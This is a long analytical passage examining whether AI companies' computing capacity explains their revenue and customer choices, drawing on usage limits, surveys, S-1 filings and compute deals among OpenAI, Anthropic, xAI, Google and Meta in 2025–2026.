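Companies can choose explanations that make their products look good, such as a shortage caused by popularity or a warning that a model is too powerful to release. OpenAI never wrote that GPT-4.5 was not worth its price; the closest it came was recommending GPT-4.1. Stated reasons are therefore weaker evidence than the details of who got access. Anthropic let token-paying customers use Fable 5 freely but put a date on subscribers' access, and OpenAI closed one plan to new customers while still serving existing ones. Both companies gave up goodwill or revenue in ways that only a capacity shortage explains. Altman's promise of tens of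 thousands of chips within a week was also useful evidence, because users could check afterwards whether the model reached them.

Prices don't make up for the missing model sizes, because a price combines the cost of serving, the company's margin and, in a shortage, a surcharge that keeps demand down. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* says that OpenAI withheld GPT-4.5's architecture and number of parameters, and Anthropic withheld the same facts about Fable 5. Without such facts, outsiders cannot tell how much of GPT-4.5's price came from its size, or whether the Opus price cut came from a better design. These launches therefore provide almost no evidence for or against the architecture claim, except for Llama 4, whose design Meta published.

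Cases that never became public may matter more than the ambiguous ones. Sora's closure became news because it had users, but the public usually doesn't hear about a product canceled before launch because it would cost too much to run. Larger models that developers chose not to train are even harder to trace. Nesov argues that the memory of eight-chip servers held models back most in 2024, but a developer who accepted that limit would have trained a smaller model and sold it at an ordinary price, without a shortage. GPT-4.5 is visible because OpenAI trained the large model anyway. Counting only launched products therefore understates how often hardware determines what a company builds.

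These cases can also exaggerate how much serving limits matter. They attracted attention because something went wrong, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released many other models in the same two years without turning anyone away. The five cases show that serving costs and capacity can limit a product, and that they did so for Astra and for Fable 5's subscribers. They can't establish how common this is, or how many customers the companies lost because of it. The behaviour of customers who ran into the limits is better evidence for that than the announcements.

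## Usage limits and customer choice when capacity is short

A subscriber on a flat monthly plan costs the provider more with every request, so AI companies have reason to cap usage even when they have chips to spare. A cap is therefore weak evidence of a shortage unless its details, such as the hours when it applies, suggest one.

### Limits on subscriptions

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscriptions, which already had a limit that reset every five hours. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025), one weekly cap covered all models together and another covered only Opus 4, the largest. Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, it said that some people ran Claude Code around the clock and that "a few outlying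 cases are very costly to support". One customer on a $200-a-month plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. An apparent copy of the notice to subscribers, *New Weekly Usage Limits for Claude Code Subscription Users*, adds that some people were sharing accounts or reselling access, and that all this was affecting capacity for everyone.

Anthropic mentions capacity in the notice, but it would probably have acted against these customers anyway, because someone who resells a $200 subscription takes business from its per-token sales. The weekly limits are stronger evidence that the flat fee was too low for the heaviest users than of a chip shortage.

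The limits of March 2026 differed because they depended on the time of day. Anthropic first offered an incentive, doubling the limits at off-peak times until 28 March, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Hit a New Reality of AI Rationing*. The weekday peak ran from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, when offices are open on both sides of the Atlantic. Days after announcing the offer, Anthropic also tightened the limits at peak hours. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, wrote that the company was adjusting the five-hour limits "to manage growing demand for Claude", in a post quoted by PCWorld's *Claude’s sudden surge in users is slowing it down for everyone* (2026). The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026) reports Shihipar's estimate that about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. He advised them to move large background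 jobs to off-peak hours.

A token costs the provider no more at nine in the morning than at midnight, and may cost less because the batches are fuller. A limit that applies only at busy times therefore makes little sense unless the chips are full then, so the March notice is the clearest evidence from Anthropic itself that it was short of capacity. Scientific American reported that some heavy users posted screenshots of a five-hour allowance used up in 20 minutes. Anthropic also stopped outside tools such as OpenClaw from drawing on flat-rate plans.

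On 29 September, 18 days after it stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers, OpenAI announced that it would add a $500 plan and, from 30 October, halve the usage included in the $200 plan (Constantin, 2026, *A new renaissance of creativity*; Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*). This doubled the price per token for subscribers who used their whole allowance. Albergotti (2026) argued in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* that the new tiers were more revealing than Dots, the assistant OpenAI presented the same day.

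But the tiers are ambiguous evidence of a shortage. They apply at all hours and have no end date, and a company losing money on its heaviest subscribers would have made the same change even with plenty of chips. Always-on assistants like Dots also make a flat fee riskier for the provider, because they keep working when the customer is away. The earlier pause in sign-ups is better evidence.

Economists would expect a company short of chips to raise its prices, but Lennart Heim told Scientific American that AI companies currently prefer to limit usage so that everybody can try the product. He expects prices to determine access eventually. Limiting subscribers is also the cheaper choice for Anthropic. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn. The weekly and peak-hour limits applied to subscriptions, which bring in much of the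 rest, so Anthropic could restrict many users while most of its income kept growing.

Outages were harder to confine than usage limits. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers faced both in the spring, and warned that a provider that buys too little capacity will lose customers to competitors.

Anthropic's purchases are further evidence of how much it wanted more capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term compute, which costs more than its long-term contracts and which it buys when demand exceeds them. That is about half of what it spent on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its two agreements with Elon Musk's SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice. A company would pay extra for capacity it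 might lose within months only if it expected the chips to earn more than they cost, either by serving customers or by freeing other chips for research.

### Is there a worldwide shortage?

Epoch AI tried to compare the supply of tokens with the demand for them. It calculated that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, depending on input length. Demand is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI used two rough methods.

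The first method starts from reported traffic. Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting input as well as output. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, Google generates about 130 million output tokens a second. Exponential View, a research newsletter, puts the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens a second. At the same ratio, the world would need about 560 million output tokens a second, or about 3% of what the racks could generate at that input length.

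The second method estimates what demand could become. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which works out to roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. About 14 million software engineers use AI daily. If each of them used Meta's average or Apple's limit, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

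Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and token use about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples each year. The table extrapolates from these estimates to show how long demand would take to catch up with supply, starting from the low and high ends of the range for software engineers.

| Input per request | Capacity at the end of 2025 (output tokens a second) | Catch-up time if demand starts at 200 million | Catch-up time if demand starts at 4 billion |
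|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

These answers range from "already" to 2030, so the tenfold and 3.4-fold growth rates alone aren't enough to work out when a shortage begins. The middle row is the most consistent because Epoch AI also assumed 25,000 input tokens when it converted Apple's and Meta's usage into output tokens.

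The calculation has errors in both directions. Its racks make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity by peak speed, so total supply is larger. But companies also use these chips for research and training, which leaves fewer for customers. Many of Google's tokens are search summaries, which may come from small models. Epoch AI also leaves out efficiency improvements, which let a small model replace a large one but make new uses affordable.

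The tenfold growth in tokens probably overstates the growth in computation, because most of an agent's input repeats earlier calls and servers can reuse the cached results. As customers move from chatting to agents, token counts can therefore rise much faster than computation, although long caches still take up memory and memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that a shortage would make tokens from large models more expensive. By autumn, Anthropic's list prices had fallen, while the effective price of OpenAI's $200 plan was about to double for its heaviest users. Prices per token can fall during a shortage if better chips and models cut costs faster than scarcity pushes prices up, so the drop at Anthropic doesn't refute Epoch AI's prediction, but it doesn't support it either.

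If the reported traffic is roughly right, the world had many times the computing capacity it needed in early 2026. Anthropic still limited its customers in the morning, California time, because the other chips belonged to other companies or were busy with other work. In a September survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of enterprises running AI in production said the AI chips they used sat idle at least half the time. These are respondents' own estimates, and an insurance company's idle chips can't serve Claude, but the survey does suggest that the shortage was concentrated at the few companies whose models people most wanted. This fits the capacity claim better than a worldwide shortage would, because a worldwide one would have held back every provider and given none an advantage.

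### How many customers the limits affect

In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude reported that usage limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT and 32% of those using Gemini.

The survey's 62% and Anthropic's estimates that its limits would affect 5% or 7% of users may describe much the same situation, because companies have many users. If each user has a 7% chance of running into a limit, a company with 14 users has a more than 60% chance that at least one of them does. The share of companies affected is therefore a poor guide to how much work they lost.

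The ranking of the three products fits Dresser's accusation that Anthropic had bought too little compute, but it could also reflect differences between their customers. People who use Claude for coding run long sessions with large inputs, so they would reach a limit sooner than people who ask a chatbot occasional questions, even if both companies had the same number of chips per customer. Comparing customers who do similar work with each product would separate the two explanations.

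The same heavy users bring in most of the money. Ramp, a corporate spending company, publishes an index based on payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that 1% of these firms account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, the typical firm in that group spent $9,568 per employee on AI, while the median firm spent about $16. Ramp's customers include an unusual number of startups and technology companies. SemiAnalysis found that many Fortune 500 companies spend much less, well under $2,000 per employee a year, even when they are keen on technology.

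A provider can therefore disappoint most of its users and lose little revenue, as long as it keeps the top 1% supplied. Failing to supply that 1% would be expensive. Anthropic warns in its filing that a change in demand from its largest customers could harm its business.

### Customers with several providers

If capacity decided which company wins, customers who ran into a limit would leave for a provider without one. Kahn found in the filing that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change that by offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. By June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under such contracts, far less than the $475 billion or more it has committed to spend on cloud computing.

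Many customers already pay a competitor, so they don't need to leave one provider to use another. In September, 55.9% of the businesses on Ramp paid for AI, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. The last two shares add up to 84.4%, which is 28.5 points more than the share that paid for any AI. So at least 28.5% of the businesses, and at least half of those that bought AI, paid both companies.

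Other surveys found similar results. The venture capital firm a16z reports in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* that 81% of the companies it surveyed were testing or using at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without* reports that among people who use AI at work, 73% used ChatGPT, 55% Gemini, 47% Microsoft's Copilot and 21% Claude. These shares total 196%, so these workers used about two of the four on average.

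A customer with two providers can move work from one to the other within a day when it hits a usage limit or an outage. Customers who did this in March would have sent OpenAI or Google some of the work that Anthropic couldn't serve, without canceling their contracts. The loss would show up in Anthropic's revenue but not in its number of paying customers.

Sources disagree about how easily customers can move work between AI providers. The companies in a16z's survey reported that switching costs were rising, which favours whichever provider they adopted first. Agent programs are probably harder to move than chats, because engineers build them around one company's tools. In an August survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 52 of the 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's agent tools named them as their main platform, compared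 with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. The samples are small, but by this measure Anthropic has more customers who keep its tools as a second option, and such customers can cut back most easily.

Customers also seem to tolerate limits for the model they prefer. In a16z's survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers had its newest and most capable models in production, compared with 46% for OpenAI's newest, and a16z credits those advanced models for Anthropic's gains. Although Claude had the smallest share in the PYMNTS survey, its users reported the strongest link between AI and doing their jobs well. People who depend on a product that much are more likely to wait for their allowance to reset, but they are also the most likely to use it up. Their loyalty may hide losses among less committed customers, who could have left without anyone asking why.

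### Customers who limit themselves

By the second half of 2026, many customers had set limits of their own. The consulting firm Accenture capped its employees' spending on Claude at $29 a month after some had spent thousands of dollars (Hale, 2026, *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude*). Apple reportedly permits some engineers about ten times that amount in a day. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Uber's technology chief reportedly used up the company's AI budget for 2026 in four months. The same article includes a consultant's secondhand, anonymous story of a client that forgot to cap its employees' use of Claude and spent half a billion dollars in a month.

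Cost isn't always the only motive for using an AI product less. Meta and Microsoft have also tried to get their employees to use Claude less (Hale, 2026, *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*), but both companies make their own AI products and have an obvious reason to prefer them.

Survey figures on cost-cutting also need careful reading. Kelly (2026), in *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise*, reports a survey by Cloudera, a data software company, which found that 89% of organizations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans this year because of token costs. A company that moves simple tasks to a cheaper model has redesigned its plans, but it may be using more AI than before. VentureBeat's figures show a narrower change. The share of enterprises that named the cost per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure rose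 from 11% in August to 23% in September.

More chips would not directly help a provider sell more to Accenture, because Accenture's budget limits how much it buys. They could help indirectly if the extra capacity lowered the price, since $29 would then buy more tokens. But the provider would do more work for the same $29.

### Price cuts and slower growth in the third quarter

The best evidence on how buyers respond to prices comes from the third quarter of 2026. Spending per employee at Ramp's top 1% of firms peaked at $9,873 in July, fell 13% in August and recovered most of the way in September, ending 3.1% below the peak. Ramp warns that this figure is volatile because the group is small. Anthropic's growth slowed over the same months, as it added $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue, compared with $6.8 billion in the quarter before.

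Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributes the slowdown among heavy spenders mainly to falling prices for the best models. A task costs about 40% less on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. A firm that moved all its AI work from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and spent 3% less would be buying about 60% more work. With the same drop in spending, a firm that used only models whose prices stayed the same would be buying 3% less. Real firms fall somewhere between the two, so flat spending can accompany a large increase in chip use.

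Price cuts explain only part of Anthropic's slowdown. SaaStr cites an estimate that they cost the company about $600 million in the quarter, or about two-fifths of the additional $1.44 billion it would have needed to match the second quarter's growth. SaaStr considers the summer holidays a minor factor, because an August dip would have to be about two and a half times as large as the one at Christmas to explain the whole gap.

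The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality, since people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. This opinion is based on users' reactions, and no measurement in the filing could confirm it. But it fits the adoption figures from Ramp, which show that the share of its businesses paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 points between August and September, while the share paying Anthropic rose by 0.25.

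### Shortage as a result of success

Anthropic added more revenue in the second quarter, when it was most visibly short of chips, than in the third, when it had much more compute. The second quarter began just after the peak-hour limits took effect, and Anthropic rented Colossus 1 during the quarter to relieve the shortage. OpenAI's case looks similar. Its share of business customers rose faster than Anthropic's in September, when it stopped selling its $200 plan.

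Popular models cause both sales and capacity shortages, so the two occurring together doesn't show that shortages help sales. A company with a bad model and few chips would have no need for usage limits. Meta had no queue of customers to turn away because Llama 4 was poorly received. Usage limits are evidence that demand exceeds what a company can serve at its chosen prices, but not of why customers want the product.

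PCWorld traces Claude's surge in users in March to the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Claude in favour of ChatGPT, after which many people moved from ChatGPT to Claude because they considered Anthropic the more principled company. Anthropic had fewer chips than OpenAI at the time, so computing capacity does not explain why these users switched.

Still, the limits imply lost sales. Anthropic could have accepted more use at peak hours, and OpenAI could have sold more $200 plans. The size of the loss depends on what else the companies could have done with their chips, because the same capacity can bring in more or less revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while its cost of serving customers, on Kahn's figures, was only 2.35 times as high. Each dollar spent on serving brought in about six times as much revenue. Cheaper chips, more efficient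 models, higher-priced products and a shift toward customers who pay by the token could all have contributed. A company that can make such a gain in a year has considerable room to grow with a fixed supply of chips, although it can't repeat the gain indefinitely.

Measuring how a shortage affects customers' choices would require following the same customers before and after they reach a usage limit and comparing them with similar customers who don't. The public surveys question different people each time or report only totals. Construction delays could provide a better test. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes between capacity that Anthropic has under contract and capacity that has power and permits, and expects the company to have to limit usage if local opposition or grid connections hold up its data centers. Such a delay would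 reduce one company's capacity for reasons unrelated to its sales, so the number of customers it lost to better-supplied rivals would measure how much capacity matters.

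## Company comparisons: computing capacity and revenue

If compute decides which companies succeed, the companies with the most chips should earn the most from AI. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so any comparison depends on outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the most detailed estimates, covering the five developers that probably had the most compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual work.

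| Company | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Annualized AI revenue, end of 2025 | Revenue per H100-equivalent | Annualized AI revenue, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Over $20 billion | About $12,000 | About $50 billion |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | About $9 billion | Under $9,000 | $81 billion |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | No comparable figure | – | No comparable figure |
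| Google | About 4 million in use, perhaps just under half for its own AI models | No comparable figure | – | No comparable figure |
| Meta | Up to 2.3 million, perhaps half for AI models | No comparable figure | – | No comparable figure |

Annualized revenue is the sales of a recent month or quarter scaled to a full year. OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from Friar's January essay, and Anthropic's comes from Epoch AI. The autumn figures come from Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, and Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

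Only OpenAI and Anthropic have revenue that outsiders can compare with their computing capacity. Google sells its Gemini models partly through its cloud business, which also rents out chips. Meta uses much of its AI to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

Epoch AI has the most information about OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from these power figures by assuming a mix of Nvidia generations. As a check, it divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible rental prices and got a similar result.

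The evidence on Anthropic is thinner. Amazon's Project Rainier gave Anthropic computing capacity equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips, and Anthropic rented many more chips from Amazon and Google outside that project. OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, a little over 70% of its own. OpenAI was arguing at the time that Anthropic had too little compute, so it had no reason to overestimate.

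At the end of 2025, OpenAI had more compute, more revenue and more revenue per chip, so comparing the two companies then would have supported the winner claim.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, about 40% of OpenAI's. Its cloud bill for the year was also just over 40% of OpenAI's.

A year later, Anthropic was ahead, with 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.96 billion, and *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives OpenAI's as $10 billion.

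Anthropic did this while spending less on compute than OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months, and if the fourth quarter matches the third, its total will be a little under 60% of OpenAI's. If revenue were proportional to compute spending, Anthropic's would be well below OpenAI's.

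At the end of 2025, Anthropic had 70% of its rival's computing capacity, measured in power, but over the whole year it had spent only 40% as much on compute. Timing explains much of the gap. Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic's spending had risen late in the year, and Anthropic's later disclosures support this. They imply that it spent about $3 billion on compute in the fourth quarter, nearly half of the year's total.

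### Sales through partners

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell part of their AI through cloud providers, but they record the revenue differently. In Mills's example, a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

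One way to make the figures comparable is to subtract the partners' cut from Anthropic's revenue. The Chinese journalist 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relays figures that Reuters found in a confidential draft of Anthropic's share-sale filing. In 2025, $2.16 billion of Anthropic's revenue, or 47%, came through Amazon and Google. The two kept about $351 million, which was 16% of those sales and less than 8% of Anthropic's total revenue. If they kept the same share of total revenue a year later, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would fall from $17.0 billion to about $15.7 billion, still 57% more than OpenAI's.

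The alternative is to add the partners' cut to OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was about $70 billion by Anthropic's method and $50 billion by its own. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by the same proportion, 40%, gives $14 billion and reduces Anthropic's lead to about 20%.

The $8 billion in Dresser's April accusation was about 27% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time. Subtracting the same share from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue leaves $12.4 billion, again more than OpenAI's. Her figure is hard to reconcile with the much smaller partners' cut in the draft filing, although Anthropic's mix of sales may have changed in the meantime.

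These conversions are rough. 董, citing Bloomberg in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, reports that investors who tried to convert the figures exactly concluded that they lacked the information to do so. The 40% adjustment for OpenAI is also surprisingly large. If its partners kept only 16 cents per dollar, as Anthropic's did, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion of partner sales, far more than OpenAI's entire revenue, so OpenAI's partners must keep much more of each sale.

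The likely reason is that Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total and estimates that they would add about 25% to it, and at most 50%. A comparison that adds Microsoft's sales to OpenAI's revenue should also add Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's compute, which leaves revenue per chip nearly unchanged.

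### What each dollar of compute earned

Anthropic reports its compute efficiency, which it defines as revenue divided by spending on compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives this figure for two quarters, and the other two can be estimated from the quarterly accounts.

| Quarter | Revenue | Spending on compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.7 |
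| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 1.7 |

Between the first two rows, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled while its compute bill rose by about a tenth. Most of the new compute arrived after that growth, so the order in this case was the reverse of the one in Friar's argument that more compute would have brought in more customers.

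Anthropic still needed computing capacity to serve the winter's growth. It could move chips from research to customers, run fuller batches or serve more efficient models, but it hasn't disclosed how much each contributed. These measures were evidently no longer enough in the spring, when the company tightened its peak-hour limits and rented Colossus 1.

Existing customers account for much of the growth. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. Over the same year, the number of customers spending more than $100,000 rose from 950 to 11,900, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. Since Anthropic was adding little compute when this growth took off, the best explanation is that its product had become much more useful to businesses, especially for programming.

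OpenAI's ratio of revenue to compute spending is much lower than Anthropic's. 董 puts OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue at about $35 billion, or 70 cents for each dollar of the $50 billion that Brockman said it would spend on compute. Anthropic earned about $1.80 per dollar in the first nine months, or $1.65 after subtracting its partners' share at the 2025 rate.

OpenAI isn't necessarily worse at using its chips, because it serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing and use compute without adding much revenue. It began showing these users advertisements in February, and by August advertising was on course to earn $1 billion a year, about 2% of the company's annualized revenue (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). OpenAI may also be spending more on research whose benefits will come later.

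Anthropic also had a much better operating margin in the third quarter. Its operating loss was $567 million after a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, while OpenAI's was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The filing did not include third-quarter accounts, which an amendment added a week later. According to Nolan, revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before, and the adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19% to 15%.

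A compute shortage may have caused the slowdown, but the spending figures don't fit that explanation well. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 70% in the second quarter and 75% in the third, while the revenue increases in those quarters were very different. Part of the third-quarter increase went on costlier short-term compute, so it bought less capacity than it appears to. New capacity can also take time to bring in sales. Ehsan's figure of $81 billion in annualized revenue, from a November amendment, is about 19% above the third quarter's pace, so growth continued into the autumn.

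The rival explanation is that Anthropic's models had become less attractive compared with OpenAI's. Mowshowitz holds this view and adds that rules on keeping customers' data made Fable harder to sell. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Compute may have helped with all of these, since training models and serving tokens at low prices both require chips.

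OpenAI's recovery was also smaller than the headlines suggest. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, but Anthropic's grew at almost the same rate. OpenAI stopped falling behind but didn't catch up, and Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's in both the second and third quarters.

I would put more weight on model quality and prices than on a shortage, for that quarter.

 The spending figures are the main reason. Anthropic's own purchases, however, show how much compute the company thinks it will need.

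### Commitments of $895 billion

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancelable hosting and compute commitments, according to 龙. By November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo notes that the commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the filing and its first amendment.

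The two totals aren't quite comparable, because the later one includes deals that may not go ahead. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) puts the part that is conditional or cancellable by Anthropic at roughly $213.8 billion, which leaves about $680 billion of firm commitments. Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total before the end of 2030.

Anthropic has about $69.8 billion in computing payments due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need about $120 billion in revenue over those twelve months, roughly 50% above its annualized November rate. This may somewhat overstate the revenue needed, since some of the payments may be for equipment that Anthropic will expense over several years.

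These commitments are the strongest evidence from Anthropic's side for the capacity claim. Amodei had bought less compute than the growth trend implied because he feared bankruptcy, but he committed to far more after Anthropic spent the spring turning customers away. Anthropic wouldn't have done this if it had found it could do without the extra chips.

The commitments also expose Anthropic to the danger Amodei had described, but the company has a large cushion. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September. Its share sale then brought in more. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would sell 956 million at $83, raising about $79 billion before fees, more than the whole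 year's compute payments. That was at least $17 billion more than the previous day's plan would have raised, and the difference exceeds a year's rent under the first Colossus agreement.

### Colossus 1

xAI is the nearest thing to a test of compute without matching demand. Its two Colossus data centers in Memphis held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its total was probably more than half of Anthropic's. If compute were enough, xAI would have had a large AI business and a use for all its chips.

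In May 2026, it instead agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, close to half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI notes is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

If Anthropic's rent to SpaceX covered only Colossus 1, it would come to about $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, or $5.70 an hour. That is nearly five times SemiAnalysis' estimate of what an H100 costs a large owner. The true price is lower because Anthropic also gets part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks it may still include a large premium. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was only about $1.35 an hour for each H100-equivalent. SpaceX may therefore earn more per H100-equivalent by renting chips to Anthropic than OpenAI earned by selling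 AI.

The deal suggests that the chips were worth more to Anthropic than to their owner, xAI. Unlike xAI, Anthropic had customers waiting for a particular model. The deal counts against the winner claim, because xAI had spare compute and ended up supplying it to a company with unmet demand. It also supports the capacity claim, since Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid so much for chips that didn't let it sell more or do more research.

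xAI's own plans complicate the story. It aims to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its total at the end of 2025, so it hasn't given up on compute. It may have preferred to train on the newer site and rent out the older one. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a large, steady rent looks good in a prospectus. A company can have these motives and weak demand at the same time, and the rent alone doesn't show how weak the demand for xAI's models was.

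### Google and Meta

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly three times as much as OpenAI rented. But Google reports that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Gemini. The other half supports search, advertising, video recommendations and Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work, including serving Gemini, uses slightly less than half of the total. That would be just under 2 million H100-equivalents, but the estimate is uncertain enough that DeepMind may have had less than OpenAI.

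According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google credited more compute and more organizational investment for the score of Gemini 4 Argon, which was above the trend of its earlier models. Google has no obvious reason to play down its researchers' ideas, so the statement is decent evidence that compute improves models. But it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of organizational investment, and it concerns the model's score rather than its sales. Google had owned more compute than anyone for some time before Argon, so it presumably devoted more of that compute to Gemini.

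Google also profits when Anthropic, a competitor, does well. Like Amazon, it invests in Anthropic, supplies it with compute, and sells Claude to its own cloud customers. In the draft filing that 龙 describes, Anthropic warned that these relationships could create conflicts of interest and hurt its access to compute. Cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate chips and how hard they promote Claude. A supplier that is short of chips and has a competing model will at some point have to choose between its own model and its customer's. Google's compute could therefore affect who wins even if it never gives Gemini a decisive lead.

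Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's compute went to AI models and half to the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. The half used for AI models would be a little over 1 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic had. The two companies had very different years, and Meta's Llama 4 was poorly received. Late in 2025, Meta moved more of its chips to its new AI laboratory and began renting compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

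Meta has had more success with AI than this comparison suggests. Its recommendation systems are large AI models, and Epoch AI considers them very effective at keeping people on its apps. Meta's chips therefore earn money through advertising, but nobody can work out how much of its advertising revenue comes from them. The comparison with Anthropic covers only selling access to models, where Meta had the compute but lacked a product that customers preferred.

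### What five companies can establish

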